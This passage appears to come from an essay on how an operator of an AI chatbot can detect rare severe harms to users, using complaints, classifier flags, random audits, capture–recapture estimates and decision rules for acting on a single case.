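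These figures assume that victims decide independently whether to complain. If the 50 victims instead work for ten small firms, and one person in each firm decides whether to complain for everyone, the chance of at least one complaint falls from 95% to 46%. The figures also assume that someone reads every complaint. If reviewers read only a fifth of them, the chance that they read at least one from a victim falls from 95% to 45%, even when victims decide independently.

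The most doubtful assumption is that the classifier can detect the harm. If nobody foresaw the harm, the flags may be no better at finding it than a random sample. Victims may also fail to notice that advice is bad when it is warm and confident, and then perhaps only one in 1,000 will complain. The next table combines all three kinds of reading under these conditions.

| Who or what can recognise the harm | 50 people harmed | 5 people harmed |
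| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier and victims | over 99.9% | 67% |
| Classifier only | over 99.9% | 55% |
| Victims only | 96% | 27% |
| Neither | 14% | 1.5% |

Hiring more reviewers would do little to improve the bottom row, since a 95% chance of finding at least one of 50 victims requires reading about 60,000 random conversations. AI models that read conversations without a list of known faults could help, as could asking people why they left. Suppose 10,000 users quit in an ordinary week and all 50 victims quit too. About one in 200 of the people who left is a victim, compared with one in 20,000 of all users. If 500 randomly chosen leavers describe their experience, there is a 92% chance that at least one is a victim. If only 100 reply, the chance is 39%.

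A platform could do the same with people whose accounts it has closed, including those who never appealed. It depends on relatives and friends to report harm to users who have died, so its complaint form should accept reports from people without an account.

### Dividing the reviewers' time

Complaints and appeals are the best source for unforeseen harms, because a user can describe a problem that the operator has no category for. Triggers suit severe harms that the operator already knows about. The two work well in sequence, because three complaints about a new fault can give the operator enough detail to build a trigger, search past conversations and find the other 47 victims.

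Summary figures are still the right tool for trends and for harms too small or scattered for one person to notice, such as a 3% loss of quality or a model that slowly becomes less accurate. They need to be broken down by group and, where possible, by user, doctor or hospital.

Random audits rarely find the 50 victims, but the operator needs these audits to estimate rates and test its triggers. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes detectors for eight risk factors for psychological harm in chatbot replies. The researchers checked 100 flagged results by hand, which let them estimate how many flags were correct. They would have needed a representative sample of all replies to estimate how many risky replies the detectors had missed or how common such replies were.

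In the invented example, a weekly sample of 1,000 random conversations includes about ten ordinary failures. After ten weeks, the operator has about 100 failures and can check how many its classifier flagged. The rare fault would turn up only about once in 20 weeks. To test whether the classifier catches something that rare, the operator could feed it copies of known bad conversations, but would learn nothing from this about harms that nobody has seen yet.

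A random audit can also give a rough estimate of the chance that the next conversation will show a new kind of failure. The Good–Turing estimate (1953) divides the number of kinds of failure that have appeared exactly once by the sample size. If 10,000 random conversations contain eight such kinds, the chance is about 8 in 10,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper limit on this chance that remains valid however often a developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough.

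But the limit, like an average, can miss severe harm to a few people. The fault that ruins everything for 50 people adds only 0.005 percentage points to the chance of a new kind of failure. A developer who stops testing when the limit reaches 0.1% could still release a system with twenty such faults.

Tax authorities have long had to divide their audits between finding offenders and measuring the overall problem. The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 randomly chosen returns a year to estimate how much tax goes unpaid. It also uses the results to train the model that helps choose returns for targeted audits. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different ways of choosing 600 returns a year.

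| How the simulation chose returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias in the estimate for all taxpayers | Standard deviation of that estimate's error | Audits that found less than $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amount | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| Mixed design | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 38% |

The mixed design audits riskier returns more often and corrects for this with weights, as Pinterest does. This sacrificed only 5% of the money and almost eliminated the bias. However, the estimates varied so much that a typical one was further from the truth than the biased estimate from purely targeted audits. An agency can reduce random error by averaging estimates over several years, but averaging doesn't remove bias.

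An operator looking for rare harm should probably put an even larger share of its reading into targeted review, because only one random conversation in 20,000 would reveal the fault, whereas nearly half of the random tax audits found at least $200.

### Estimating how many victims every method missed

An operator that knows about a fault can use capture–recapture to estimate how many victims it has not found. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and to Lincoln, who applied it to waterfowl in 1930.

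Suppose that over a year complaints identify 60 victims and flagged conversations identify 80, with 24 people on both lists. The flags caught 24 of the 60 complainants, or 40%. If they also caught 40% of all victims, the 80 people they identified must be 40% of the total. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ for the lengths of the two lists and $m$ for the overlap,

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 80}{24} = 200.$$

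The two lists contain 116 different people, so about 84 victims are missing from both.

This method works only if being on one list doesn't change a victim's chance of being on the other. People who complain may also swear at the chatbot, which sets off the classifier. If that raises the overlap from 24 to 40, the estimate falls to 120, although the true number is still 200. If the classifier mostly catches people who would never complain, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

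According to *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, both sources must also use the same definition of a case and cover the same period and place, nobody may enter or leave the population, and researchers must recognise everyone who is on both lists. An operator that removes usernames before review would have trouble matching people across the lists.

The estimate can be far too low, as it was in the Dutch hospitals. Staff reported ten adverse events and patients reported nine, with one event on both lists. The formula therefore gives a total of 90, but the record reviewers had found 498. A standard correction for small numbers lowers the estimate further, to 54. The two lists may not have been independent, but the overlap is too small to tell, since independent lists would still have had about a 17% chance of sharing at least one event.

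Two AI reviewers would be a poor choice for compiling the two lists, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine got the same 51 questions wrong. If their mistakes had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Kohli calculates that the nine models together gave about as much information as two independent judges.

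Suppose two AI reviewers each find half of 1,000 harmful conversations. If they worked independently, 250 conversations would be found by both, and the formula would give the correct total. If their misses were as strongly correlated as those of the average pair in Kohli's test, about 348 would be found by both, and the formula would give a total of about 720. That correlation comes from a different task, so it indicates only the direction and rough size of the error.

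An operator can guarantee independence by making one of the lists a random sample. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues did this for 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (2025). Validated hospital reports identified 64 patients whose cancer had returned. Reviewers also read the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 with recurrences, including 12 of the 64.

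The simple formula gives about 165 recurrences. Doerfler and colleagues prefer to keep the 64 known cases and scale up only the 19 that the random sample added, which gives about 162 (95% interval 130 to 204). The hospitals had therefore reported roughly 40% of recurrences. The random sample alone gives a similar total but a wider interval, 113 to 206.

The timing of the random sample also matters. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) recommends drawing it after voluntary testing has closed, so that the sampling doesn't change who comes forward. Similarly, an operator that phoned a random sample of users in the middle of the month might prompt some of them to complain.

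This design works only if the harm is common enough for the random sample to contain several cases. It would suit wrongful account closures, if a few in every hundred closures are mistakes. If a harm occurs in one conversation out of 20,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will usually contain no cases, and the formula would then divide by zero.

### When one case is enough to act

Reading a conversation after the event rarely helps anyone unless it leads to further action. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the share of errors that remains among unreviewed AI answers,

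$$\varrho = \pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of all answers that are wrong, $R$ the share of wrong answers that reviewers read, and $b$ the share of all answers that they read. In the invented example, the 1,000 flagged conversations include about eight of the 1,000 harmful ones. The rate of harm among the unread conversations therefore falls only from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 20,160. The operator has to use those eight cases to find and fix the fault.

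A simple rule is to act when

$$q \times L > C,$$

where $q$ is the probability that the case reflects a continuing fault, $L$ is the harm that acting now would prevent if it does, and $C$ is the cost of acting, including harm to people who lose a useful service. Suppose a week's delay would seriously harm another 50 people. An action as costly as serious harm to one person is worth taking if the probability is above 2%. An action as costly as harm to 25 people needs a probability above 50%.

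Under this rule, one credible severe case is enough for the operator to save the records, contact the person and search for similar cases. If 6% of victims complain, the operator should expect, on average, one complaint for about every 17 victims. Withdrawing a feature usually takes more evidence. The CDC and the FDA, for example, had six cases of a condition so rare that about one would have been expected by chance.

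One case can still justify withdrawing a feature if the cause is clear and would affect others. Hospital software that sends an emergency alert to the wrong person needs fixing whether or not the patient was harmed. A suicide after conversations with a chatbot is harder to interpret, because some of a billion users will die by suicide whatever the chatbot does. Someone has to read the conversations before deciding what the death shows about the product.

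Rules also need to account for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose a reviewer recognises 80% of harmful conversations and wrongly judges 1% of harmless ones to be severe. In a week with 1,000 flagged conversations, that gives about six real cases and ten false ones. If a second, independent reviewer has to agree, the operator keeps about five real cases a week and gets a false one about once in ten weeks. Two reviewers who share prejudices will remove fewer false cases.

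The operator could let one reviewer start a search but require two to agree before it bans someone or calls the police. Waiting for agreement makes less sense when someone may be in immediate danger and the action is an offer of help.

A rule also needs a deadline and a named person with the authority to act. HHS OIG found that few of the harm events American hospitals captured led to safety improvements. An AI company could add more classifiers and get the same result if nobody had the authority to stop a release.

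Reading the flagged conversations is hard on reviewers. It takes about 83 hours a week, and many of the conversations may describe abuse or suicide. Two reviewers could do this full time, or all six could spend about 14 hours each on it and the rest of their time on complaints and random conversations. Sharing the work seems better, because someone who sees more than 99 false alarms for every real case may start to dismiss flags without reading carefully. The operator could check for this by occasionally including a conversation whose correct rating it already knows.

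Reading randomly chosen conversations is the hardest audit to justify on privacy grounds, since nearly everyone whose conversation is read has suffered no serious harm. Over a year, reviewers who read 1,000 conversations a week would see something written by about 5% of users. That is a reason to keep the random sample no larger than the operator needs to estimate rates and test its triggers. When someone complains, the operator can ask for permission to read the conversation.

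### Vivid cases and larger harms

Critics can object that this approach favours dramatic stories. A death or a false accusation gets attention, while a small loss for millions of people doesn't, even if it adds up to more harm. The Janssen pause gives the objection some support. Six cases prompted it, and it made Americans less willing to take a vaccine that was expected to prevent far more deaths than it caused. People who chose another vaccine lost little, but those who stayed unvaccinated took on a greater risk than the clots posed.

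Rough arithmetic can favour either side. Suppose the six reviewers could instead prevent a tenth of the ordinary failures, 20,000 a week, and each failure wastes two minutes. They would save users about 35,000 hours a year. Preventing one death a year that would have cost someone 40 years of life saves ten times as much. But if a diffuse fault wastes an hour a week for each of the million users, that is 52 million hours a year, and the reviewers should work on that first. (Some people would reject the whole calculation, on the grounds that no number of wasted minutes adds up to a death.)

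The objection applies more to how organisations respond to a case than to the search for cases. Six reviewers are a small expense for a service with a million users, and the operator can fix their number in advance so that one shocking case doesn't divert everyone from other work. Before it moves engineers from other projects, it can search for similar conversations and estimate how many people the fault affects. The operator can help a single victim directly, whereas an estimate of 50,000 victims would show that the case was the first sign of a large problem.

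Publicity also helps some victims more than others. The BBC helped Lucia get her Instagram account back, while others with equally good cases may never have reached a journalist. In the weekly plan, reviewers read a conversation because of a complaint, a flag or a random draw, so a victim doesn't need to attract publicity first.
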